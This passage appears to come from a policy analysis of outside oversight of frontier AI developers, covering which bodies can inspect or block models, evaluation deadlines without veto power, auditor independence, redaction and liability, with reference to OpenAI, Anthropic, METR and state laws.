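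In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), OpenAI said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

| Body | What it can see | What it can judge | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's leadership | Everything | Whether to proceed | Training, internal use and release |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Risks, incidents and practices, in public | Nothing |
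| OpenAI's assessors | Material chosen for each assessment | The questions in their agreements | Nothing |
| CAISI | What developers agree to share | Capabilities and security | Nothing |
| European Commission | Documents and models covered by the AI Act | Compliance and systemic risk | Release in the EU, usually after it has begun |
| California and New York, under their frontier AI laws | Published frameworks and required reports | Whether a developer broke the law | No permission power; California can seek fines |
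| A court in a case like California's | Evidence in the lawsuit | Whether the conduct was unlawful | Possibly any stage, by court order, usually after harm |

No outside body in the table can routinely examine a model and block it before employees start using it. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators do this if Congress passed it.

### A deadline without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry out evaluations.

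An agency with enough staff for a year's evaluations can still miss deadlines when developers submit models at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has three teams, each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks, and a model can go on sale eight weeks after it is submitted, even if its evaluation is unfinished. The agency can complete 26 evaluations a year, and five developers that each submit four models a year need only 20. But if all five submit a model in the same week, the agency finishes three evaluations after six weeks and the other two after 12. Those last two models can go on sale four weeks before their results arrive.

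If the agency had the power to hold models back, the same shortage would cause a four-week delay instead of two untested releases. Alternatively, the agency could hire two more teams. It could then handle about 43 models a year, but its staff would have work for less than half their time. A legislature might reasonably pay for that spare capacity, but budget officials would be tempted to cut it.

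Adding teams would not help the agency meet the eight-week deadline if a single evaluation, such as a long laboratory trial, took longer than that. Developers could also use up the time by providing access slowly, unless the eight weeks began only once the agency had everything it needed.

Private assessors have the same problem. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they had 144 hours on site, or around 12 minutes for each of the roughly 700 agents that had taken part. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, and acknowledged that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers.

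Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar objection to METR's work at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams, with decades of practice behind them. Six people can still find real problems, since a single METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in three weeks. But they cannot conclude that the areas they had no time to examine are safe.

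Khan also warns that if Congress cancels state laws before a federal system works, developers will have fewer duties than they do now. OpenAI's blueprint would replace the state laws with a federal one, but CAISI has yet to develop many of the necessary tests. Khan suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

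### Independence

The companies choose who examines them, and sometimes pay for the work. Anthropic is directly funding Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to lead one of its embedded evaluations. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

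Outside funding makes an assessor only partly independent of the laboratories. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need laboratories' fees. But it still needs them to grant it access, which is why it offered to let companies leave the pilot quietly. An assessor has a reason to be tactful if a company can decline to invite it back, even if it takes no money from that company.

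Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient terms, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have taken a smaller step by requiring AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and letting the public report misconduct.

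These measures would make assessors more trustworthy, but assessors would still need a company's invitation unless they had a legal right of access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, which is a limited substitute for that right. The Trust had not used this power on the August report when Mowshowitz (2026) examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Confidentiality

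Some of the evidence that outsiders most need is also valuable to competitors or thieves. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report make readers rely on METR's judgment much more than METR thinks ideal. Assessors can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an assessor holding secrets from several laboratories would be an attractive target.

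These are good reasons to limit what assessors publish and copy, but weaker reasons to limit what they see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict nondisclosure agreements. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would get a redacted version.

Khan wants developers to file unredacted safety reports with a regulator, because the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint would not check whether the redactions were justified. The regulator could then also judge what needed to be redacted, though the public still could not verify the evidence.

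### Liability

A company might use a favorable audit as a defense when someone sues it. The original 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have given developers a similar defense in some injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Such a defense could persuade companies to accept audits, but they would then want whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy, and victims could lose compensation because of an auditor's mistake.

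Amodei rejects that trade, arguing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Auditors could also face lawsuits, even for honest work. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors that applies only if they follow established good practice and that still leaves victims someone to sue.

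Khan sees liability as the backstop that would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint real consequences, but notes that the blueprint reduces it to a single principle. Liability can deter carelessness before an agency finishes its tests. It is weakest against the largest catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has and a judgment would come too late for the people harmed.
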